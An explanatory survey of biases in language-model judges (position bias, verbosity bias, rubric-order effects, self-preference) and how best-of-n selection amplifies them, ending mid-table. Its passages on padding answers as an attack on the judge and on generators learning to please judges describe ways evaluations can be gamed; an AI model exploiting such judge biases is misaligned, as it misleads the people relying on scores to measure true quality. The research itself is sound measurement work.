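# Biases of language-model judges and their amplification under best-of-n selection

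## How a language model is used to judge and select answers

A language model is a program that continues text, and with a suitable prompt it can grade text as well as write it. Researchers call this grading "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Developers use it to compare models, filter training data, and choose among several answers a model has written to the same question. In the last case, the model that writes the answers is called the generator, and the judge is often the same model with a different prompt.

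Several kinds of model can assess answers, and they are easy to confuse. A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score or compare answers. A verifier is a judge that returns only "correct" or "incorrect". A reward model is trained only to output a number for an answer. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that reward models depend on their training data and often fail to carry over to new domains, while ordinary judges give scores too coarse to separate similar answers. Despite its name, their own system is a judge but not a verifier by these definitions, because it outputs graded scores.

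### Where no exact check exists

The best way to choose an answer is to check whether it is correct. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when one can measure correctness against a definitive ground truth, as with the final number in a maths problem or a runnable program. Many cases have no such check, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers among them.

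Older standard metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, note that these metrics perform poorly on open-ended tasks. Human readers do better, but a model judge costs orders of magnitude less than a human annotator, according to Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. Specialised questions also require annotators with specialist knowledge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out that when a model acts on its own in a live environment, nobody has collected the right answers beforehand.

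A model judge is a substitute for a real check, and it tends to be less accurate where a real check is available. *OpenComputer* (2026) asked human annotators which of 120 computer tasks AI agents had completed successfully. A hand-written checking program agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, and a model judge agreed on 95. The program could read the exact state of the application, whereas the judge had to infer it from screenshots and a record of the agent's actions.

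### The judging formats

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) sorts judging into pointwise, pairwise and listwise forms. In pointwise judging, the prompt contains the question and one answer, and the judge outputs a score or a verdict. A typical prompt, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), includes a reference answer and instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, give an explanation, and then give a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can read. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two answers, and the judge outputs "A", "B" or, if the prompt allows it, a tie. A listwise judge sees all the candidates together and outputs a ranking or just the best one. Some methods mix these forms. For example, Kwok and colleagues show the judge two answers at once but ask for a separate score for each.

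Comparing the scores or ranks of two answers turns any of these outputs into a preference, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does. The formats are still not interchangeable, mostly because of ties, which leave the choice among the top-scoring answers to chance. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges assess the same 15,406 answers in five formats. At least two answers shared the top score in 77–78% of prompts with a plain accept or reject, 60–66% with a scale from 1 to 5, and 40–47% with a scale from 0 to 100. The long scale helped less than its length suggests because the judges used only 33 to 37 of its 101 values, mostly multiples of five.

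A language model's score doesn't have to be rounded to a whole number. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or number, and Kwok and colleagues average the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities. If the model puts 0.6 on a 7 and 0.4 on an 8, the answer gets 7.4 instead of 7.

Direct comparison is another way to avoid ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge 7,000 pairs of answers. Scoring the answers separately left 59.8% of the pairs tied, while asking which was better left 3.9% tied. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the comparisons agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time, so most of the added choices were informative. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gives some reason to worry that a judge made to choose will do so arbitrarily.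 Two smaller OpenAI models kept naming winners between answers they had scored nearly equally, though Yagubyan had deliberately chosen evenly matched answers. Comparison also introduces position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Gondara and colleagues found this bias in all three of their judges, but the judges did not all favour the same position.

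### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to put a judge to work on a generator's output:

1. Draw *n* candidate answers to one prompt from the generator, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. Give each candidate a score.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score, and break ties at random.

Best-of-n selection is also called "rejection sampling" or "reranking", and OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses both names. It requires more computation per question but no further training of the generator, and it can work surprisingly well. In WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, using a reward model rather than a prompted judge to pick the best of 64 answers beat a version trained with reinforcement learning.

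With pairwise judging, the second step becomes a tournament. A full round-robin takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 190 for 20 candidates. Kwok and colleagues reduce this number by first arranging the candidates in a random ring and comparing neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second. The top *k* candidates from that round are then compared with every other candidate. With 20 candidates and *k* = 3, this takes 74 comparisons in total.

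A judge can only select from the answers that the generator has produced. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, Kwok and colleagues pooled the runs of every system on the public leaderboard and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks. Selection with their judge reached a success rate of 86.5%. The difference explains why people work on better judges, though it shouldn't all be attributed to the judge's mistakes, because the 98.9% figure draws on the entire leaderboard.

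Majority voting selects an answer without a judge by returning the one that occurs most often among the samples. It works for a number or a multiple-choice letter but not for an essay, because no two sampled essays match. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* that the majority can be wrong when the samples repeat similar mistakes.

### Search with a model in several roles

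Best-of-n judges answers only once they are complete. In scaffolded search, a program repeatedly calls language models to propose, evaluate and keep or discard candidates while the work is still in progress. Two systems from 2023 established this approach.

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes first steps such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. In response to a second prompt, the same model rates whether it can still reach 24 from there as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collects three such ratings for each partial solution, keeps the best five partial solutions, and repeats until all three steps are complete. This method solved 74% of the games, compared with 4% when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning in one go. When a partial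 solution is hard to rate by itself, such as a plan for a piece of creative writing, the method uses listwise judging instead, with the model voting among the alternatives.

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning, in which the model proposes an action and also predicts the state of the world after it. The program turns further outputs of the same model into a reward for the step. One such reward is the probability that the model's next word is "Yes" when asked "Is this reasoning step correct?" Another is how often the model gives the same answer when the program samples it several times. Monte Carlo tree search then extends the branches with high estimated reward, with some allowance for branches it has rarely visited, and passes the rewards from the end of each path back to the earlier steps.

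With Meta's LLaMA-33B model, the method solved 64% of a set of block-stacking puzzles on which step-by-step prompting failed almost completely. For these puzzles, Hao and colleagues scored each action by its likelihood and by the number of goal conditions that the predicted state met. They left out the "Is this correct?" question, so the result isn't evidence that the model is good at grading itself.

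Newer systems run such loops over whole programs and research projects. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) compares ten of these systems, most of which score candidates with code or a simulator. AI Scientist-v2, which writes research papers, adds a model judge, and in ml-intern the agent itself is the judge. A loop ranks many more candidates than appear in its final round. Akhbari recommends counting everything the system evaluated over the whole run, because each evaluation was a chance for a candidate with a misleading score to be selected.

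### The score and the true quality

Every system described so far maximises a score, but its users want the true quality that the score is supposed to measure, such as correctness or the preference of careful human readers. Akhbari treats true quality as impossible to compute in practice. Experiments therefore need a substitute for it, which is worth checking before one trusts the result. Gondara and colleagues, for instance, compare their judges with scores from GPT-4, so they report "agreement" rather than "accuracy".

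Best-of-n selection depends only on how a judge ranks the candidates for the same prompt, so recognizing that some questions are easier than others does not help it choose between them. Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but 0.27 within prompts. Selecting by score captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick.

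A score can miss true quality in two ways, and one can write it as a sum:

score = true quality + systematic error + random error

Random error changes when the same judge assesses the same answers again. Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times and found that on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. The order of the answers varied between repeats, so this figure probably includes position bias as well as chance. Taking a majority vote over repeated comparisons reduces random error, and about 11 repeats were enough to match the 50-repeat verdict with 95% probability. However, the vote only identifies the verdict the judge gives most often, which may be wrong.

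Collecting more comparisons does not remove a judge's systematic errors. Examples are verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer answers beyond what their content warrants, and self-preference, a tendency to overrate answers from the judge's own model. Xu and colleagues prove that if a judge adds a fixed bonus for some feature, it will rank a worse answer above a better one whenever the bonus exceeds the gap in quality, and that no number of further comparisons will correct the ranking.

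Selection makes this worse because of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An example with four candidates from Landesberg shows both kinds of error. Their true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Suppose the last is the longest. One judge can't tell the four apart. Another scores them perfectly except that it adds 0.25 to the longest answer.

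| Candidate | True quality | Judge that ties them all | Judge that adds 0.25 for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| D (longest) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The first judge chooses at random, so the expected quality is the average of the four, about 0.74. The second always picks D, whose quality is 0.68, so it does worse than random choice even though three of its four scores are exactly right. Its scores overstate quality by about 0.06 on average across the pool, but by 0.25 for the candidate it selects. The same would happen if B or C were the longest, with winning scores of 0.95 and 0.94 respectively. The bias would do no harm only if A were the longest.

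A third judge has no bias but makes random errors, so its scores scatter around the true quality with a standard deviation of 0.10. In a single run, it scores B above A about 8% of the time. Averaging 25 independent runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, a tenth of the gap between A and B, so A practically always wins. Averaging 25 runs of the judge that rewards length leaves D's score at 0.93.

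## Experiments on position and length bias

Experimenters can detect some of a judge's errors without knowing which answer is better. They change something that has no bearing on quality, such as the order of two answers or the amount of filler in one of them, and check whether the verdict changes. Length can mislead both prompted judges and reward models, but the order test suits only prompted judges, because a reward model normally scores one answer at a time.

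### The swap test

The test for position bias shows the judge the same pair twice:

1. Show a question with answer A first and answer B second, and record the verdict.
2. Repeat the call with B first and A second.
3. Convert both verdicts from positions to answers. A judge that replies "the first one" both times has voted once for A and once for B.
4. Count the share of pairs on which the two verdicts differ.

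*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* ran this test in 2023 on Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All of them showed strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, by Wang and colleagues, showed the same year that reordering the answers was enough to manipulate a ranking. According to Li and colleagues, many later projects adopted the MT-Bench paper's rule of counting a pair with conflicting verdicts as a tie.

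Some verdicts change by chance, as in Yagubyan's repeated comparisons, rather than because the judge prefers a position. The direction of the changes can help tell the two apart, since chance alone should favour the first and second positions about equally.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, with ties allowed. On average, 35.2% of the verdicts changed when the order of the answers was swapped. In 15.0% of cases the judge chose whichever answer came first in both orders, and in 4.2% it chose whichever came second. The other changes, 16% of cases, were switches between a tie and a winner. Chance can't easily explain why judges favored the first position so much more often than the second.

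The average combines two different kinds of judge, though. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B showed clear position bias, picking the first answer in both orders 45.7% of the time and the second only 3.5% of the time. The larger Qwen3-32B changed 31.9% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped but favoured the two positions almost equally (4.9% and 5.7%), so it was unstable without having much position bias. The swap rate alone would not distinguish these two cases.

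### How large the position effect is

Three sets of measurements give an idea of the range. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran the swap test on 1,120 pairs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to be hard for judges. The third set is from PRIMEAPE.

| Judge | Source of the measurement | Verdicts changed by the swap |
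|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | same | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | same | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yang and colleagues | 32.0% |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | same | 11.7–14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mikhailov and colleagues | 68.9% |
| GPT-5 | same | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | same | 12.6% |

Within each set, the more capable judges change fewer verdicts. Across the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested for bias, accuracy on LLMBar correlated with swap rate at −0.957. But the improvement is not steady, since MiniMax M2.7, the newest MiniMax release, has a swap rate of 14.7%, the top of their range. These models may not be a best case either, because GLM-5.1, from another company, was the most accurate judge on LLMBar.

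Comparisons between the sets are much less reliable. Qwen3-1.7B looks steadier on LLMBar than the larger Qwen3-4B does on the 1,120 pairs, but the difference probably comes more from the pairs than from the judges. Allowing ties also affects the results, because every switch between a tie and a winner counts as a change.

General capability is also a poor guide to any one judge. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, gave three judges the same pairs of news summaries in both orders, with the randomness of sampling turned off. The order decided between the two answers in 142 comparisons for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 329 for GPT-4o-mini and 908 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku chose the second answer both times in 794 of its 908, and the first answer both times in just one. (The rest followed no clear pattern.)

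Most of the 2023 judges showed the opposite preference, favouring the first answer. The result for Haiku is unlikely to be a quirk of that dataset. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three other benchmarks, and they list Claude Haiku 4.5 among five order-sensitive judges. A correction for position bias that assumes judges favour the first answer would make this judge worse.

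### Why close pairs are the most exposed

A judge with a moderate position bias will still recognise a correct answer next to gibberish. The bias decides the outcome only when the difference in quality is too small to outweigh it. The model in BayesJudge makes this exact. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge chooses A divided by the probability that it chooses B:

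log-odds with A first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds with A second = 2θ − 2β

Here θ is the preference for A that doesn't depend on the order, and β is the judge's preference for the first position. A negative β means a preference for the second. With only one order, θ and β are impossible to separate, because a high log-odds could come from either. With both orders, adding the two lines cancels β and subtracting them cancels θ.

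The favoured answer changes after a swap only if the two log-odds have opposite signs, which happens when β is larger than θ in absolute value. Zhang and colleagues estimate β at about −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini. Leaving ties aside, the model then gives these probabilities:

| θ, the preference for A | Chance of choosing A when A is first | Chance of choosing A when A is second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no difference) | 24% | 76% |
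| 0.3 (slightly better) | 37% | 85% |
| 1.5 (clearly better) | 87% | 98% |

In the first two rows, the judge favours whichever answer comes second. In the third row, A wins in both orders, although position still has some influence. For Claude Haiku 4.5, β is estimated at about −2.35, so even with a θ of 1.5, the judge would favour the other answer when A comes first. With two equally good answers, the odds that Haiku picks the second are about 110 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.25 to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

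Under this model, larger judges could have lower swap rates because they have less position bias, because they are better at telling answers apart, or both. The correlation that Yang and colleagues found is consistent with all three explanations. A weak judge may barely detect a difference in quality that is clear to a strong one, in which case its θ is small and a modest β is enough to change its verdict.

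Cai and colleagues use a closely related model to show that estimating position bias does not always require judging each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. If each answer has a fixed score, the three score differences add up to zero, so the sum of the three log-odds is three times the position effect. Researchers can therefore estimate the bias from existing comparisons if the fixed-score assumption holds.

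The evidence that closeness in quality affects position bias is consistent but not especially strong. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, cite a study by Shi and colleagues in which the gap in quality had a significant effect on position bias and the difference in length did not. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) tested this on pairs of research papers and found that verdicts were more consistent when the gap between the papers' review scores was larger. The relationship was statistically significant but weak. Review scores are a rough measure of quality, which would weaken the relationship even if the theory were right.

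The PRIMEAPE results also suggest that judges tend to be more consistent on criteria where human annotators see fewer ties. Annotators saw ties on overall quality in only 13.8% of cases, and the judges' consistency was highest on that criterion, at 70.3%. On truthfulness, annotators saw ties in 72.4% of cases and the judges' consistency was 61.9%. Safety is a partial exception, with even more ties than truthfulness but slightly higher consistency.

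In best-of-n selection, the candidates come from one generator and are often similar. A benchmark that pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's may therefore understate how often position decides the choice there.

### Position inside a scoring rubric

Position bias may also affect pointwise judging, where the judge sees just one answer. The prompt often contains a rubric that lists what each score means. Picking a score from it resembles answering a multiple-choice question, and the scores also have positions in the list.

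Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues tested this with six open-weight judges (models that anyone can download). If the scores are always listed in order and most answers deserve a 4, an unbiased judge should pick the fourth option most of the time. To separate this from position bias, they had the judges score every answer ten times on a five-point rubric, rotating the list so that each score appeared exactly twice in each position. A judge that attends only to the descriptions would then choose each position 20% of the time.

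On SummEval, a set of news summaries, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time. Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each position close to 20% of the time. The direction of each judge's preference was mostly the same across datasets, and changing the randomness of sampling had little effect on its strength. Both results are what one would expect of a systematic error. For five of the six judges, the bias was smallest on scales with three or five options and larger on scales with two or nine.

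The order of the criteria also affects scores. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest difference between the best and worst positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. Typical differences were 0.2 to 0.5 points.

A shift that raised every candidate's score equally would not affect selection, so Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues also looked at rankings. For prompts with four candidate answers, they compared the ranking from the usual order of score options with the ranking averaged over the rotated orders. The top answer changed on 15–41% of the prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no average preference for a position, changed its top answer on 21–38% of prompts.

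Some of these changes may be less serious than they sound. Whole-number scores often tie, and averaging over different orders breaks the ties, so the new winner may be no worse than the old one. But if a system returns only one answer, the layout of the rubric still affects which one the user sees.

### Whether reasoning makes a judge steadier

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A judge that works through both answers this way would plausibly be less affected by their order. The cleanest test compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using Qwen3-4B on 1,000 items sampled from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences.

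Turning reasoning on raised average consistency after a swap from 83.4% to 91.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from hard material. Consistency on ordinary chat was 95.3% either way, while on reasoning problems it rose from 76.4% to 96.4%. In the model above, this looks more like an increase in θ than a decrease in β. The judge became better at identifying the correct solution, so fewer comparisons were close enough for position to change the verdict.

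In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often different models' correct verdicts became wrong when they moved the better answer from first position to second. The rates were 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 9.1% for o4-mini and 9.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which they class as reasoning models. The rate was 25.4% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 45.8% for Qwen3-8B.

These models differ in many ways besides reasoning. The test can also miss bias because it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. A judge that always chose the second answer would be wrong from the start, so none of its verdicts could count. A judge that behaves like Haiku could therefore appear less biased than it is.

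In other experiments, more reasoning did not consistently reduce position bias. When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to medium on a set of stories, its uneven use of rubric positions fell sharply, but at high effort it rose again somewhat. Asking judges to check each answer step by step reduced the position effect by only 8% on average. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the scores that a judge gave in the two orders, with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference, even where it increased the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives most weight to large differences, so the reasoning seems to have made extreme reversals more common. But when judges ranked a whole list, an intermediate step before the final ranking reduced position bias.

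Cai and colleagues give another counterexample, since one of their five order-sensitive judges is DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a very small reasoning model. Reasoning helps a judge that can work out which answer is better, but one can't assume it prevents order sensitivity without running the swap test.

### The padding test

The equivalent test for length changes the amount of text without changing the content:

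1. Have the judge compare two answers, and record its preference.
2. Lengthen one of them with text that adds no information.
3. Have the judge compare them again, and count how often its preference changes.

Added text with no content can't improve an answer, so a judge that switches to the padded answer has made an error. A switch away from it may be reasonable, because filler wastes the reader's time, so a careful count should record the direction of each switch. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* applied this idea directly by treating the lengthened answer as an attack on the judge, which succeeded if the judge rated the new version above the old one.

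Yang and colleagues added the same generic, harmless string of text in every test on LLMBar. The measured effect was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models, a larger drop than in the swap test. But a judge that reacts to meaningless filler in about one case in eight is still easy to exploit. Fixed filler is also about the easiest kind to recognise, and a generator that has learned to please a judge would be unlikely to repeat one stock sentence.

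More realistic tests rewrite the answers. Jayarao and colleagues had another model make the worse answer wordier, using only questions with verifiable answers. Qwen3-4B kept its verdict 73.9% of the time without reasoning and 83.5% with it. In both modes, the added words changed its verdict more often than swapping the order of the answers did.

Zhou and colleagues made the worse answer longer and the better one more concise. The share of correct verdicts that became wrong was 66.0% for GPT-3.5, 41.2% for Qwen3-8B, 30.5% for o4-mini, 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.0% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges rank differently here than in the position test. Kimi did poorly when the answers were swapped, but it was less affected by length than two of the three reasoning models. A judge's consistency on one test is therefore weak evidence that it will be consistent on the other.

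The same experiment included seven reward models, with rates from 12.5% to 38.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate. It is built on Qwen3-8B, which had a rate of 41.2% when used as a prompted judge, so training a model to score answers does not necessarily increase its length bias. Zhou and colleagues attribute the robustness of the Skywork models to larger and cleaner sets of human preferences.

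A model that rewrites responses may accidentally change their content, a risk that fixed filler avoids. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each rewritten pair and kept only those where its choice still matched the original human preference. This removes pairs spoiled by the rewriting, but also any pair in which the extra length led Gemini to prefer the wrong response. The test set may therefore lack some of the most misleading examples, and the true rates could be higher.

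### When a longer answer is better

Padding tests show that judges can reward length for its own sake, but not that a judge is wrong whenever it prefers the longer of two ordinary answers. The longer answer may cover more of the question, show its working or mention an exception that the shorter one missed. If readers want those things, a judge's preference for longer answers is partly justified.

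Human preferences support much of this objection. In PRIMEAPE, annotators preferred the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, with an adjustment for ties, and the judges preferred it in 64.9%. If 50% is neutral, the judges leaned towards longer answers by about 15 points and the annotators by about 10. The judges therefore exceeded the human preference by only about 5 points, and counting all 15 as verbosity bias would overstate the bias by a factor of about three.

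The remaining 5 points depend on how much the two answers differed in length. Where the lengths differed by less than a quarter, the judges' preferences on overall quality matched the annotators' almost exactly. Where one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Averaged over languages and criteria, the excess was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while two small judges favoured length slightly less than people did. When the annotators called a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

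Even so, human readers are not a perfect standard. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) defines verbosity bias as a tendency of both human and model judges. If both favor long answers because they look thorough, comparing their preferences will not reveal the bias. In Hindi, for example, the annotators preferred longer answers 77.0% of the time and the judges slightly less often. The longer Hindi answers may have been better, or the annotators may have given too much credit for length. Mikhailov and colleagues had only one annotator for each pair, so they could not check how far another reader would have agreed.

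Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, approaches the problem through statistics. AlpacaEval ranks language models by their win rate, the share of instructions on which a judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model. Because the judge tends to favour length, a developer can raise the win rate by making the model wordier. The length-controlled version fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

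log-odds of a win = effect of the model + effect of the length difference + effect of the instruction's difficulty

It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. This estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of winning a comparison, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and the regression attributes 0.30 of that to length. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a 53% chance.

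This makes the ranking harder to manipulate by padding, but the regression doesn't account for why the longer answers won. It would give the same 0.30 whether the extra text was empty phrases or a worked example that readers needed. In the second case, the adjustment removes credit the model earned. Comparison with human raters has the opposite fault, because it accepts any preference for length that people share, even an unjustified one.

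Neither method shows whether a particular long answer deserves to win, because a length-controlled win rate is a model's average over many instructions and the human comparison gives a judge's average over many pairs. Best-of-n chooses among individual candidates, and the longest may be the most complete or merely the most padded.

Length bias is easiest to identify on questions with a checkable answer, because extra words don't make a wrong answer right. In open-ended writing, the value of length depends on what the reader wanted. In the experiment by Jayarao and colleagues, the judge without reasoning kept its verdict on 88.3% of reasoning problems after the wrong answer became wordier, but on only 59.5% of difficult chat questions, where the differences between answers are subtler.

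## Experiments on self-preference

Self-preference is the rating a judge gives its own model's answers minus the rating their quality warrants. An experimenter can swap the order of two answers, or pad one of them, and leave everything else the same. Authorship is harder to isolate, because changing which model writes an answer also changes the answer, which may be better or worse. Researchers don't observe the warranted rating directly, and much of the disagreement about self-preference comes from the different ways they estimate it. The judges in all the experiments below are prompted language models, not reward models.

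### Why a judge's win rate for its own answers is not enough

The obvious measure is how often a judge picks its own model's answer over a rival's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use a short formula to show what is wrong with it:

chance of choosing its own answer = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is how much better the judge's own answer really is, b is the bonus the judge gives it for being its own, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. A judge picks its own answer 73% of the time if that answer is better by 1 and gets no bonus, or if it is no better and gets a bonus of 1. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the win rate that an unbiased judge would give. The result is 0 in the first case and 23 percentage points in the second.

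After the subtraction, Qwen2.5-72B had, if anything, rated its own answers slightly too low. As a judge, it gave them a 52.3% win rate over those of Llama-3.1-70B, while the combined verdict of three other models gave them 54.5%. Comparing Qwen's verdict only with Llama's would have suggested a mild bias, since Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%.

A difference in win rates is an imperfect measure of self-preference, because the same bonus changes the win rate less when one answer is clearly better. A bonus of 0.5 in log-odds raises a 50% win rate to 62%, but a 95% win rate only to 97%.

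Rankings have a similar ceiling. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of rival answers, and Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8%. The other judges also put Opus near the top and Qwen near the bottom, so these win rates are weak evidence of bias. Ansari and colleagues instead compare the rank an answer gets from its own model with the average rank it gets from the seven others. By this measure, even Qwen favoured its own answers, by 0.32 places, and Opus favoured its own by 0.97. The other judges already ranked Opus's answers about second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and its bias may be stronger than this measure can show.

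### Where the quality baseline comes from

Human votes are the most direct baseline for measuring self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as a judge agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed 42.5% of the time. The paper defines the bias as the difference between these rates. GPT-4's bias was 0.520, the largest among eight judges. Three weak models had negative values.

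That figure probably overstates the bias. In the underlying data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs (87.6%) and GPT-4 preferred it in 2,012 (89.9%), so the difference in win rates is only 2.3 points. The two measures differ because human votes are noisy. When most readers prefer GPT-4's answers, a second reader would reverse many of the rare votes against them. Wataoka and colleagues' measure counts each such reversal as self-preference when GPT-4 makes it.

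Other models can provide a cheaper baseline than human annotators. The three models that Chen, Wang and colleagues used agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. Against this baseline, the excess self-preference was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14B version. However, the outside judges may have preferences of their own, which the experimenter could mistake for quality.

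A different approach is to compare only answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 requests from 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. On deliberately difficult cases, this classification matched human groupings 79.8% of the time. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

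1. Show the judge its own answer and an equally good one from another model, in both orders.
2. Count how often it picks its own answer both times.
3. Do the same for equal pairs in which neither answer is its own, with one of the two marked in advance as the target.
4. Subtract the second rate from the first.

The results ranged from 74.1% − 43.4% = 30.7 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to 19.3% − 42.2% = −22.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The subtraction is needed because judges differ in how consistently they choose. Llama 3.2 3B scored almost exactly zero only because position bias meant it hardly ever picked the same answer in both orders, so its score is not evidence of fairness.

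Yang, Hu and colleagues also say that the subtraction removes a judge's general style preferences, which seems doubtful. Their baseline includes each pair of outside answers twice, with each answer as the target once, so a preference for bullet points helps one target exactly as much as it hurts the other and cancels out. A judge that favors bullet points and also writes them would still appear to prefer its own answers.

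### How much of the preference is justified

Problems with known answers avoid the need for anyone's opinion. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, gave 11 judges maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models. For pairs with exactly one correct answer, they define two measures:

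- **Legitimate share:** of the pairs where the judge chose its own answer, the share where that answer was correct.
- **Harmful propensity:** of the pairs where its own answer was wrong and the other correct, the share where it still chose its own.

On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of about 97% and a harmful propensity of 86%. Both figures are possible because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose its own answer is correct in 960 of 1,000 such pairs, and it chooses that answer in 950 of them. If it also chooses its own answer in 34 of the other 40 pairs, then 950 of its 984 votes for itself are justified, but it still votes for itself in 85% of the pairs where it is wrong.

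Better models had a higher legitimate share, and on the maths and multiple-choice questions they also had a higher harmful propensity. Most of a strong judge's preference for itself is therefore deserved, at least on questions like these, but the undeserved part occurs on questions where a second opinion would have been useful.

A judge may vote for its own wrong answer without favouring itself, because a model that can't solve a problem may be misled just as easily by another model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, while keeping the better answer it was compared with. If the judge votes for its own answer more often than for the replacement, the difference may be real self-preference.

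| Judge and task | Average vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
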